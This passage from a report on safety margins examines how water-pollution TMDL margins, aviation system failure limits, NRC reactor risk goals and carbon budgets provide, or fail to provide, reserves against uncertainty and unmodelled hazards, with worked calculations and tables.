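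In its guidance, the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency traces its 10% margin of safety to example TMDLs in federal guidance. It concedes that the figure is difficult to justify scientifically without a statistical analysis or another explicit method, such as aiming for a target stricter than the standard. Without such support, the agency suggests explaining the margin as "best professional judgement" that leaves the sources a reasonable and achievable allocation. This reasoning is partly backwards, because it makes the size of the margin depend on how much the sources can cut their pollution.

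Hantush (2009), in *Estimation of TMDLs and Margin of Safety under Conditions of Uncertainty*, called the choice of a margin of safety largely arbitrary. Camacho, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *A framework for uncertainty and risk analysis in Total Maximum Daily Load*, found that explicit uncertainty analysis was still rare and that the margins were often subjective.

States vary the margin somewhat. Nunoo and colleagues found that it was generally larger for lakes and for waters that states protect for aquatic life. A larger margin for lakes seems sensible because phosphorus can stay in lake sediment for years, so a mistake takes longer to undo. That is a reason to want more confidence in a lake's limit, but it doesn't establish how much confidence a given percentage provides.

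### How much confidence a percentage buys

Suppose analysts estimate that a river can take a median of 100 kg of a pollutant a day, meaning the true capacity is equally likely to be higher or lower. Suppose also that the estimate has a lognormal error with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 30%. A lognormal error multiplies the estimate, so the true capacity can never be negative and is as likely to be below half the estimate as above double it.

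The first step is to convert the coefficient of variation into a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale:

σ = √ln(1 + 0.30²) = 0.294

If the state wants 90% confidence that the river will meet its standard, it needs a load that the true capacity exceeds with 90% probability. On the logarithmic scale, that load is 1.28 standard deviations below the median:

100 × e^(−1.28 × 0.294) ≈ 69 kg

So the margin has to be about 31%. The customary 10% margin sets the limit at 90 kg, which is ln(100/90)/0.294, or 0.36, standard deviations below the median. This gives a confidence of about 64%, compared with 50% for no margin.

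The answer depends heavily on how good the estimate is:

| Coefficient of variation of the capacity estimate | Confidence from a 10% margin | Margin needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 12% |
| 20% | 70% | 22% |
| 30% | 64% | 31% |
| 50% | 59% | 45% |
| 100% | 55% | 66% |

A 10% margin gives 90% confidence only if the coefficient of variation is about 8%, a precision that would be hard to achieve for a river that receives runoff from farms and streets. The result also depends on whether the 100 kg is the median or the mean of the possible values. If it is the mean, the margin needed for 90% confidence rises to 34%, and a 10% margin gives only 58% confidence.

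A flat 10% may still be enough, since a state might reasonably accept 64% confidence if the harm is mild and easy to reverse. But a state that uses a flat 10% doesn't know what level of confidence it has accepted.

### Why states rarely do the calculation

Dilks and Freedman (2004), in *Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development*, identified three barriers. Practitioners had little experience estimating the uncertainty in a TMDL. No policy specified how much protection the margin should provide. Where data were poor, a properly calculated margin could be large enough to make the TMDL impossible to implement.

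In their method, someone with authority first sets the missing policy by choosing the level of protection. Analysts then choose an implicit or explicit way to provide it. This order matters because the level of protection can change the margin as much as the data do. In the river example, raising the confidence level from 75% to 95% increases the required margin from 18% to 38% with the same data. The last step is to check whether the margin is feasible. If it isn't, the state may use adaptive management, in which it starts with the cuts it can make, monitors the water and adjusts the limits later.

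The feasibility problem arises in cases like the table's bottom row, where the coefficient of variation is 100% and the sources would have to share 34 kg of an estimated 100 kg. Minnesota's guidance objects that the least studied waters would then get the strictest controls, even though expensive controls should be based on a sound understanding of what is wrong with the water.

That objection has some merit, especially for a farmer or a small town that would pay for precautions because the state knows too little about the river. But reducing the margin to save money doesn't make the capacity estimate any better. A state could settle for a 10% margin on a poorly understood river and publish its confidence that the plan will work, perhaps 55%. Residents would then know that the plan was only slightly more likely to work than to fail. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, by Crumpacker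 and Butkus, similarly urged analysts to tell policymakers and the public about the uncertainty, because pressure to finish TMDLs often led to analyses with insufficient data.

### What calculated margins depend on

Published methods for calculating a margin agree that no single percentage suits every water body, but they start from different parts of the problem.

Zhang and Yu (2004), in *Applying the First-Order Error Analysis in Determining the Margin of Safety*, wanted a more objective margin than the usual 5–10%. They reworked a TMDL for nitrate in Muddy Creek and Dry River, Virginia, using first-order error analysis, which estimates how much the uncertainty in each of a model's inputs contributes to the uncertainty in its result. In the simplest case, where the result is proportional to each input and the inputs vary independently, the squares of the inputs' coefficients of variation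 add up to the square of the result's. If the coefficients are 27% for rainfall, 10% for fertiliser use and 8% for the soil, the squares sum to about 0.089, and the result's coefficient of variation is about 30%, the same as in the river example. Rainfall accounts for more than four-fifths of the sum, so removing all uncertainty about the fertiliser and the soil would reduce the margin for 90% confidence only from 31% to 29%.

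In the Virginia case, precipitation was by far the largest source of uncertainty, so the margin should differ between regions with steady rainfall and regions with erratic rainfall. This also means that most of the margin accounts for natural variation in the weather, which further study of the watershed would not remove.

In *Risk-Based Margins of Safety for Phosphorus TMDLs in Lakes* (2010), Langseth and Brown defined the margin as a structural engineer would for a beam, as the difference between the load a lake is expected to withstand and the load it is expected to receive. They chose the difference to give an acceptable risk of failure. The advantage over a flat percentage is that nobody can calculate the margin without first stating the acceptable risk.

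Walker (2003), in *Consideration of Variability and Uncertainty in Phosphorus Total Maximum Daily Loads for Lakes*, examined more closely what counts as failure. States usually express a lake's goal as an average phosphorus concentration over a season or a year, but people notice algal blooms, which are extreme events. Walker related the average to the frequency of blooms, so a state can aim for a frequency it considers acceptable.

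Zhang and Yu's margin grew as nonpoint sources, such as farms, had to provide a greater share of the total reduction. Walker independently expected the margin to grow with the percentage reduction required, because the forecast then depends more on assumptions about how well the control measures will work. A factory's permit specifies what it may discharge, but nobody knows in advance how much phosphorus a strip of grass beside a field will catch. A flat 10% therefore provides the least confidence in TMDLs that rely on large cuts in farm runoff, which are often also the hardest to enforce. Walker proposed proceeding in stages and using the data from each to improve the model, which reduces both the margin and its cost.

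### Cautious assumptions

Because analysts seldom calculate an implicit margin, its size can be surprising in either direction.

A list of cautious assumptions may not show how large a safety margin they create. Suppose a model multiplies four independent inputs with equally large lognormal errors, and analysts set each input at a level that the true value has only a 10% chance of exceeding. They can then be about 99.5% confident in the result, rather than 90%, because all four inputs are unlikely to be that bad at once. Polluters would pay for far more protection than anyone had chosen. But if analysts overstate by 20% a source that contributes 5% of the pollution, the margin is only 1% of the total.

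Double counting is another risk. Federal rules require a TMDL to account for critical conditions, such as low river flow in a dry summer. If a state assumes low flow to satisfy that rule and then cites the same assumption as its margin of safety, it has added no protection against uncertainty. The safety factors inside a water quality standard raise a similar problem. Under Minnesota's guidance, these count as an implicit margin, but a factor that allows for differences between laboratory fish and wild fish may already be needed for that purpose, and it doesn't correct an error in the estimated load.

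Implicit margins are also hard to audit. A reviewer can check that a state has described its assumptions, as EPA requires, and still not know whether together they amount to a margin of 2% or 40%.

Despite these problems, cautious assumptions let analysts add caution where they think the model is weak, without inventing a probability distribution for an error they barely understand. Some assumptions also provide protection that a source can't use up. The Anacostia court illustrated this with a source that may discharge 5 units on any one day but only 100 in a month. A model that assumes 5 units every day predicts 1,825 units a year, while the monthly limit allows only 1,200. The model overstates the source by 625 units, about a third of its prediction. The monthly limit prevents the source from using up this gap, whereas a sewage works can grow into its permitted flow. The protection for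 the whole river may still be modest if most of the sediment comes from storm drains.

Analysts can measure an implicit margin by rerunning the model with best estimates instead of cautious assumptions. Crumpacker and Butkus showed how to quantify implicit margins in case studies of disease-causing organisms, toxic substances, excess nutrients and high stream temperatures. They recommended that TMDLs routinely include these figures. Dilks and Freedman's method also includes guidance on calculating the margin that cautious assumptions provide. A state that reports this figure discloses the size of its margin and keeps the main advantage of an implicit margin, which is that caution is applied where the model is weak.

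### What courts have accepted

Courts have upheld both kinds of margin. New York's 10% margin came under review when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged EPA's approval of phosphorus TMDLs for eight New York City reservoirs. Judge Pooler (2001), writing for a federal appeals court in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Muszynski*, held that EPA could reasonably consider 10% sufficient because the model's predictions of phosphorus concentrations closely matched measurements.

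In *Anacostia Riverkeeper*, two environmental groups argued that an implicit margin was unacceptable because nobody could measure or verify it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, holding that the margin the Act requires doesn't have to be quantifiable and that EPA had adequately explained how each of the four assumptions made the predicted water dirtier than the real water would be.

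These rulings provide little evidence that the margins were large enough. Judges asked whether EPA had considered the relevant factors and given a rational explanation, and they deferred to the agency on technical questions. Under that test, a court could uphold both a 10% margin that gives 85% confidence and one that gives 55%, as long as EPA had explained each. Close calibration is a good reason to accept a small margin for errors in a model of existing pollution, but it is not a good reason to accept a small margin for sources that appear later.

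A challenge to the margin of safety can still contribute to a reversal. In 2008 the Conservation Law Foundation sued over EPA's 2002 approval of Vermont's phosphorus TMDL for Lake Champlain. According to EPA's *2002 Lake Champlain TMDL Disapproval Decision*, the complaint's allegations included an inadequate margin of safety, weak limits on permit holders, and a lack of assurance that nonpoint pollution would fall. EPA eventually disapproved the TMDL, but the reversal can't be attributed to the margin alone.

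### Pollutants and sources missing from the list

A margin of safety gives no protection against an unlisted pollutant. Each TMDL covers a named pollutant, so a 10% margin for phosphorus does not change the limit on a pesticide, or create one if nobody has identified the pesticide as a problem. EPA's 1991 guidance describes two approaches that are more useful for this purpose. One is to test the toxicity of a whole discharge, usually by exposing small animals or plants to it, and the other is to survey the life in the water. Either can reveal harm before anyone knows which chemical is responsible. EPA preferred to combine both with limits on individual chemicals when protecting aquatic life.

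The margin can, however, absorb some of the load from unlisted sources of a listed pollutant. In the earlier example of a river with an estimated capacity of 100 kg, if a forgotten landfill adds 12 kg a day, the total load with the 31% margin rises from 69 to 81 kg, and the confidence of meeting the standard falls from 90% to about 77%. With the customary 10% margin, the load rises from 90 to 102 kg, and the confidence falls from 64% to about 47%.

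Better uncertainty analysis doesn't account for pollution sources missing from the model, because first-order error analysis only adds up the uncertainty from the model's inputs. The calculated 31% would be the same whether the watershed contained no forgotten landfills or five. To include such sources, analysts would need a separate estimate of how much pollution earlier inventories had missed.

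*Uncertainty Between the Criterion and the Designated Use*, a conference paper on TMDL margins, describes the margin as an allowance for error in forecasting whether the water will meet its criterion, such as a maximum phosphorus concentration. If the criterion itself is too lenient, a river can meet it easily and still be unfit for fish. The Act's wording on thermal pollution is broader and requires the margin to allow for lack of knowledge in developing the criteria themselves.

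The Anacostia TMDL had an omission of this kind. The court accepted its margin but found EPA's approval arbitrary because the agency had checked the limits only against the water clarity that aquatic life needs. EPA had not shown that the river would be clear enough for swimming, boating or people's enjoyment of its appearance. The four cautious assumptions made the forecast of clarity safer, but they could not show whether the clarity target was strict enough for those uses.

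For uncertainties that nobody can quantify, EPA's 1991 guidance recommends a large margin and follow-up monitoring, but it gives no figure for the margin. This is the closest the guidance comes to a reserve for the unknown. The monitoring may matter more than the margin, because it can detect the landfill's pollution, and the state must revise the TMDL if the water fails its standard.

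## Setting limits stricter than the total requires: aircraft systems and nuclear reactors

Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on particular kinds of failure, such as one occurrence of a catastrophic fault per billion flight hours, or one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Water regulators instead subtract a margin from a total and share out the rest. If a system that meets the aviation or nuclear limits would be safer than the total risk target requires, the difference may serve as a reserve, depending on how regulators chose the limits and what else uses it up.

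### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, explains the origin of the FAA's limit in an appendix. The figure comes from British regulators, who were writing a safety standard for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that a severe accident happened about once per million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once per 10 million flight hours.

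The Concorde standard applied that total to all catastrophic failure conditions together. A failure condition is a dangerous state, such as the loss of all cockpit displays, that results from one or more failures or errors. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

During Concorde's certification, the regulators found that analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities was onerous and somewhat impractical. So in their general airworthiness rules they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

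1 in 10 million per hour ÷ 100 conditions = 1 in a billion per hour for each condition

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and still uses the same figure. The approach is convenient because engineers working on the brakes don't need to know the results for the autopilot. But it also allows a manufacturer to show that every condition meets its limit without anyone checking the total. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

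Other sources explain the same number differently. Pike (2010) quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who starts with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours. If each of ten subsystems has ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none should happen in the life of the fleet, each failure gets a limit of about 1 in a billion per hour. MathPages expresses the limit as a chance of less than 1 in 100 that a given system failure causes a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours.

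In Rushby's version, if all 100 failures were exactly as likely as the limit allows, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. If the fleet flew ten times as many hours, the expected number would be ten.

In the version from the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. That difference is the improvement they were asking for, not a reserve, because they divided the whole of the stricter total among 100 assumed conditions.

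### What the hundred conditions leave over

In the FAA's account, the limit of 1 in a billion includes no share for failures nobody foresaw. A hundred conditions at that limit together use the whole 1 in 10 million, so the reserve fraction is zero. The other nine-tenths of the original accident rate isn't a reserve either, because it covers accidents with other causes.

Any slack depends on how the real number of conditions compares with the assumed 100 and on how strictly the FAA applies the limit. The guidance requires a probability "on the order of" 1 in a billion, and the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times higher.

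| Catastrophic conditions on the aircraft | Total if each is at 1 in a billion | Total if each is at 3 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 in 10 million | 1.2 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 300 | 3 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million |

With 40 conditions at the stated limit, 60% of the total is unused, so the true risk could be 2.5 times the listed risk without exceeding the total. With 300 conditions at that limit, the listed risk alone is three times the total. If every condition used the full tolerance, 34 would be enough to exceed the total, and 300 would come close to the original accident rate from all causes.

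These are worst cases, because a real aircraft will have some conditions well below the limit. If 300 conditions averaged a tenth of the limit, they would use only 30% of the total. So the slack can't be calculated from the number of conditions alone.

Little public evidence exists on how many catastrophic conditions real assessments list. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that few whole-aircraft conditions can be catastrophic, and gives unrecoverable loss of control as one example. That suggests a count well under 100, but the count depends on how finely analysts divide the conditions. Loss of control might be one entry in an assessment of the whole aircraft and 20 entries in assessments of its separate systems. With a fixed limit per entry, the finer list allows 20 times as much risk for the same outcome. Manufacturers' assessments would show the actual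 counts, but the FAA's guidance acknowledges that a manufacturer may refuse to release its proprietary data even to a company modifying the aircraft.

The equal shares also leave out some known sources of risk. Mistakes in requirements or software can cause accidents through aircraft systems, but the FAA classifies them as errors rather than failures, though errors may cause failures. It controls them mainly through disciplined development and checking, since testing a complex system exhaustively may be impossible. The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate probabilities for flight crew errors. An aircraft with exactly 100 conditions, all at their limits, could therefore still exceed the total because of mistakes that analysts knew were possible but could not quantify.

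The FAA has kept the figures because experience in service has shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. That experience is a good reason to keep the whole method, which includes much more than the numerical limit, but it doesn't show that the limit contains a margin for unknown hazards.

### The ban on catastrophic single failures

Much of the protection against unforeseen failures comes from a rule that doesn't depend on probabilities. Designers must assume that any single element, component or connection could fail during any flight, however unlikely, and the failure must not be catastrophic. A manufacturer normally can't justify a valve whose failure would be catastrophic by calculating that it will fail only once in a trillion hours. The Concorde standard therefore set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic conditions, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) stated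 that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing.

The rule helps against unknown hazards because it applies to the failure of a part, whatever the cause. Suppose analysts list wear, leaks and loss of power as the ways a hydraulic pump can fail. Years later, a new hydraulic fluid dissolves one of the pump's seals. The analysts hadn't listed that mechanism, so the probability they calculated was too low. But the designers had to assume that the pump would fail, however low that probability was, and a second pump with a different seal keeps the controls working.

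If a pump and its backup have the same seal, both may fail. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers have to look for shared causes such as contaminated fluid, a local fire, a common power supply or the same maintenance mistake on both sides. They also inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. The FAA notes that such studies can reveal failures analysts would not otherwise foresee.

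A shared cause can matter far more than the individual failure rates. Suppose each of two control channels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, both will fail about once in 10 million hours. That rate is a thousand times higher and uses the entire original total for aircraft systems.

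Hidden failures weaken the rule in a similar way. If a backup valve has been stuck for months and nobody knows, the next failure could be catastrophic. Manufacturers must eliminate important hidden failures as far as practical and limit how long the rest can go unnoticed. One accepted method is to limit the chance that a hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000. The remaining component can then fail about once per million hours, because 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in a million per hour gives 1 in a billion per hour.

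The rule doesn't apply to certain single failures that other regulations cover, such as an engine rotor that bursts out of its casing. The FAA will also ignore a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply wouldn't happen, but the manufacturer can't use a probability calculation to show this. The second exception relies on the same human judgement about what is possible that produces gaps in lists of hazards.

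The guidance does mention unforeseeable conditions once, when it lists "margins or factors of safety" as a fail-safe design technique. These give a part more strength or capacity than it should need. A manufacturer can provide these physical margins without holding any of the 1 in 10 million in reserve.

The FAA also recommends extra caution in the analysis or the design when data are too poor to validate an important assumption, as with a novel system. The manufacturer may later use service data to relax some of this caution, for example by inspecting the system less often. But if experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can occur, a calculated probability of 1 in a billion is not enough to show compliance.

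### Nuclear health objectives and the goals beneath them

Nuclear regulation sets limits on accidents that are stricter than its limit on harm requires. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two quantitative health objectives, which limit the risk from a nuclear plant to 0.1% of the comparable risk that people already face.

The objective for early deaths covers people living within a mile of the plant. Other accidents, such as car crashes, kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so a reactor may add at most 5 in 10 million. The objective for cancer covers people within 10 miles. About 1 in 500 people die of cancer each year, so the limit is 2 in a million.

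To check a reactor against these objectives, analysts have to estimate how often the core will be damaged, whether the containment building will hold, how much radioactive material will escape and how many people it will kill. The NRC therefore uses two subsidiary goals that require only the earlier estimates. Core damage should happen less than once per 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate effectively, should happen less than once per 100,000 reactor-years.

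An appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, a 2007 research report, connects the goals with the health objectives. Its basic calculation is:

yearly risk to a person = yearly frequency of the accident × chance that the accident kills that person

For early deaths, analysts assumed a bad case in which the containment has a large opening and the release begins before effective evacuation. In an earlier risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia, the highest chance of early death in such an accident was 3% for people within a mile. Multiplying 3% by 1 in 100,000 gives 3 in 10 million, which is below the limit of 5 in 10 million.

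For cancer, analysts assumed that every damaged core led to a large release through an open containment, after the surrounding population had evacuated. Estimates of the chance of fatal cancer from such a release were very uncertain, so they chose a value from the high end of the range, about 4 in 1,000. If core damage occurs once per 10,000 years, the risk is 4 in 10 million a year, below the limit of 20 in 10 million.

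| | Early death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, per year | 5 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |
| Estimated risk for a reactor exactly at the subsidiary goal | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Gap as a share of the health objective | 40% | 80% |
| Largest underestimation factor the gap covers | 1.7 | 5 |

The NRC's later State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which modelled selected severe accidents at Surry and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, suggest that the gap is larger. The simulated accidents developed more slowly and released less radioactive material than assumed in earlier studies, and the estimated risk of early death was essentially zero. If the chance of fatal cancer were a tenth of that in the 2007 calculation, a reactor at the core damage goal would use only 2% of the cancer limit.

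But SOARCA studied how selected accidents would unfold, so it provides much less evidence about the frequency or consequences of accidents that nobody has modelled.

Estimates of core damage frequency are also uncertain. In the older assessment of Surry, the NRC estimated an average of 4 core damage accidents per 100,000 years, well below the goal of 10, but the upper end of its uncertainty range was 13. Even at that rate, the 2007 method would give a cancer risk of about 5 in 10 million, a quarter of the limit. The gap is therefore wide enough to cover quite a large error in the frequency of accidents already in the model.

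### Is the gap a reserve?

The gap could protect against unknown hazards, but the NRC gave different reasons for the subsidiary goals. The 2007 report describes them as more conservative than the health objectives. They were meant to focus on reactor design and avoid a full calculation of health effects for every proposed plant change. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, also says that estimating risks against the health objectives is more complex and takes more resources.

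Some of the gap appears to come from rounding. If a large early release carries a 3% chance of early death, a plant could have one about once per 60,000 years and still meet the health objective. The goal of once per 100,000 years is the next stricter power of ten. The larger gap for cancer comes partly from using a high estimate of the chance of death and assuming that the containment never holds. These are cautious assumptions about the consequences of accidents, so the gap is an implicit margin.

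The margin below the limit could still cover an unmodelled accident. Suppose analysts calculate that a reactor is exactly at the core damage goal, but their assessment omits a kind of accident that happens as often as all the listed accidents combined. The true rate of core damage is then twice the goal. By the 2007 method, the cancer risk rises from 4 to 8 in 10 million, which is still less than half the limit.

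The gap for early deaths is too small to absorb a similar surprise. If unlisted accidents doubled the rate of large early releases, the risk of early death would rise from 3 to 6 in 10 million and exceed the objective.

Risk models could realistically omit some types of accident. In its later work on five plants, the NRC reported that experience had revealed types of failure that were less well recognised at the time of its Reactor Safety Study in the 1970s, including leaking seals on reactor coolant pumps and causes that could disable several systems together. Experience had also revealed new ways to recover from an accident, so not all of the discoveries increased the estimated risk. The record of actual core melts provides another test of how much the models had missed.

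An unlisted accident might also have worse consequences than a listed one. The Surry figures are for accidents that begin inside the plant. The cancer calculation assumes that people evacuate effectively, but an earthquake that damaged the reactor could also block the roads. A reserve that covers five times as many ordinary accidents might cover far fewer unlisted ones if those are deadlier.

Even when it is large enough, the gap protects only the health objectives. In the example with twice the expected core damage, fewer people die than the limit allows, but core damage occurs twice as often as the goal permits. Nearby residents may have to leave their homes, and land may be contaminated. The 2007 report leaves open whether meeting the health objectives would also protect the environment adequately. For someone who mainly wants to avoid an evacuation, a reactor exactly at the core damage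 goal has no margin.

The gap also has to cover some known risks. The 1986 policy let analysts leave sabotage out of the calculation, and the 2007 report noted that nobody knew how often such attacks would happen. Any harm from sabotage would leave less of the gap for accidents that nobody had imagined.

Other reactors at the same site also add risk. The 2007 calculation applies to one reactor and leaves open whether another proposed measure of risk should cover each plant or the whole site. If four reactors at one site were exactly at the subsidiary goals, a person living nearby would face an early death risk of 12 in 10 million and a cancer risk of 16 in 10 million. If the health objectives applied to the whole site, the early death limit would be exceeded and only a fifth of the cancer limit would remain. The known risk from the additional reactors would use up the reserve for unknown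 hazards, as happens when a river's margin of safety is used for new factories.

### How regulators or applicants could spend the gap

A regulator could openly use up the gap by relaxing the subsidiary goals. Under the 2007 estimate of cancer risk, core damage could happen once per 2,000 years, five times as often as the present goal allows, without exceeding the cancer objective. But the estimated risk would then equal the limit, and any accident missing from the model would push the true risk over it.

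The gap can also disappear without any change in the health objectives if an applicant skips the subsidiary goals and calculates health risks directly. With a better model in which the chance of fatal cancer after core damage is 4 in 10,000, a calculated rate of core damage of once per 200 years would just meet the cancer objective. If unmodelled accidents doubled that rate, the risk would be twice the limit. If the applicant had kept the old goal of once per 10,000 years and accidents doubled that rate, the risk would be only 4% of the limit.

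No regulator is likely to approve a reactor expected to damage its core once every 200 years, and other safety rules would probably prohibit it. But any applicant who replaces a cautious assumption with a better estimate reduces the implicit margin in the same way. If the regulator gives credit for the whole improvement, no margin remains for accidents missing from the list.

The 2007 report would also have allowed an applicant to use the gap in emergency planning, by proposing a smaller emergency zone or different protective actions based on the plant's own risks. A reactor that would release little radioactive material, and slowly, in an accident may not need the same plan as an older one. But if the estimate of a small, slow release is wrong, the reduced plan may be inadequate too. The report therefore kept emergency planning as a protective measure for every design and made other protection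 a key consideration in any reduction.

The same report proposed a safeguard similar to aviation's ban on single failures. Designers could use a realistic estimate of the release from each accident in most of their analysis. But when choosing a site and deciding what the containment had to withstand, they would have to assume a larger release from an accident otherwise excluded from the design. The plant would then have some protection against a serious release even if analysts had missed the event that started it. This is an example of defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers so that one failure doesn't lead to harm.

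### The goals in current NRC rules

As of October 2026, neither the health objectives nor the subsidiary goals are fixed legal limits for every US reactor. The health objectives began as a policy statement, and the NRC has long used measures of overall risk alongside more specific requirements. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes these measures as one factor in earlier regulatory decisions and contrasts this with the NRC's proposed Part 53, a new set of rules that would have made such a measure a licensing requirement.

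The NRC announced the final Part 53 on March 25, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). It took effect on April 29, according to the policy summary site PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026). Part 53 is optional, so developers can still use either of two older routes to a licence, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains.

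The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reported that the NRC changed how it treated the health objectives before the rule became final. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* notes that the NRC did not write the objectives into the regulations as binding limits, although the final rule still refers to them. The institute, which supports nuclear power, complains that the rule has no single, transparent standard for what counts as safe enough.

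Applicants instead propose their own measures of total risk and the levels they intend to meet. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants' probabilistic risk assessments are expected to cover external hazards, interactions among several reactor modules, and risks from new fuels and coolants. This should reduce the number of possible accidents missing from the assessments. The NRC says the proposed levels are not a "real-time requirement", so a plant presumably would not be in immediate violation if a newly identified accident scenario raised its calculated risk.

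Part 53 supplements these calculations with other requirements. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that a person at the edge of a plant's exclusion area must not receive a radiation dose of more than 25 rem in any two-hour period from a design-basis accident, one of the standard accidents that the plant must be able to withstand. For other accidents, an applicant must show defence in depth as well as an acceptable total risk.

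The size of any gap will depend on which risk levels the NRC accepts. In 2026 it published a draft guide for comment, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on approaches its staff would find acceptable. If an applicant may set its target equal to a health objective and use best estimates throughout, a plant could meet the target with no numerical margin for unmodelled accidents. To keep a margin of 80%, as in the 2007 cancer calculation, the NRC would have to require a target of 4 in 10 million and state that the remaining 16 in 10 million is for accidents missing from the assessment.

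## Subtracting an estimate for processes the model leaves out: carbon budgets

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit while keeping a chosen chance of staying under a temperature limit. When climate scientists calculate it, they estimate the effect of processes that their main models leave out and subtract that from the budget. This deals with omissions more directly than the NRC's approach does, because the NRC did not choose the gap beneath its health objectives to cover accidents missing from its risk models.

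A budget is possible because CO2 warms the planet roughly in proportion to the total amount that people have ever emitted. The calculation is:

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future warming from causes other than CO2) ÷ warming per tonne of CO2 − recent emissions − feedback term

The "recent emissions" are those since the midpoint of the decade scientists use to measure warming so far. They measure human-caused warming over a decade because a single year can be unusually warm or cool. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, the observed temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but human-caused warming was 1.36°C. El Niño and unusually warm Atlantic waters explain the difference.

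*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures for a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24°C on average over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C. Other gases and the loss of cooling air pollution will add about 0.10°C, leaving 0.16°C for CO2. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, so 0.16°C allows about 360 billion tonnes. People had already emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and the feedback term subtracts another 7 billion. The published budget is 130 billion tonnes, slightly less than these figures imply, presumably because of rounding. At 2025 rates, people would emit that much in a little over three years.

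The feedback term is the closest thing in the calculation to a reserve. An Earth system feedback is a process that warming triggers and that then speeds up or slows further warming. The best-known example is permafrost thaw. Permafrost is frozen ground that contains plant remains, and when it thaws, microbes break them down and release CO2 and methane, which warm the planet further.

### From a round number to a rate per degree

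*Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) points out that the models first used to calculate carbon budgets did not include permafrost carbon. When MacDougall and colleagues added permafrost carbon to one model in 2015, the budget for 2°C fell by about 10%.

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated the effect of the missing feedbacks but did not subtract it from its main budgets. The summary of its report *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* gives a budget of 580 billion tonnes from 2018 for a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C, or 420 billion for a 66% chance. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands would reduce these budgets by up to 100 billion tonnes this century, and by more after that.

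The IPCC acknowledged that the evidence for the 100 billion tonnes was limited. Lowe and Bernie had estimated about 100 billion tonnes from an older understanding of the feedbacks. Burke and colleagues put the permafrost effect at about 20 billion by 2100, while Comyn-Platt and colleagues estimated 116 billion for permafrost and wetlands together. The IPCC also used the same round number to cover uncertainty about how much the planet would keep warming after emissions stopped.

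Because the IPCC stated the deduction separately, anyone who used the budgets had to remember to make it. *Simulation and evaluation of sustainable climate trajectories for aviation* (2021) subtracted 100 billion tonnes before calculating aviation's share. If that share were 3%, aviation would get 14.4 billion tonnes with the deduction and 17.4 billion without it.

The IPCC moved the deduction into the calculation itself in its Sixth Assessment Report. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, called the earlier figure crude and said the new one covered many other feedbacks as well as permafrost. The new deduction was 26 ± 97 billion tonnes for each further degree of warming. The report also included a separate term for the risk that warming continues after emissions stop, with a central estimate of zero.

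### The deduction as a share of the budget

These deductions can be compared with other reserves by dividing each one by the budget before the deduction. The Sixth Assessment started from 1.07°C of past warming, which left 0.43°C before 1.5°C. At 26 billion tonnes per degree, the deduction was about 11 billion tonnes. After subtracting it, the IPCC published a budget of 500 billion tonnes from 2020.

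| Budget for 1.5°C | Before the deduction (billion tonnes) | Deduction (billion tonnes) | Reserve fraction r | Largest K covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 report, 50% chance | 580 | up to 100 | 17% | 1.21 |
| 2018 report, 66% chance | 420 | up to 100 | 24% | 1.31 |
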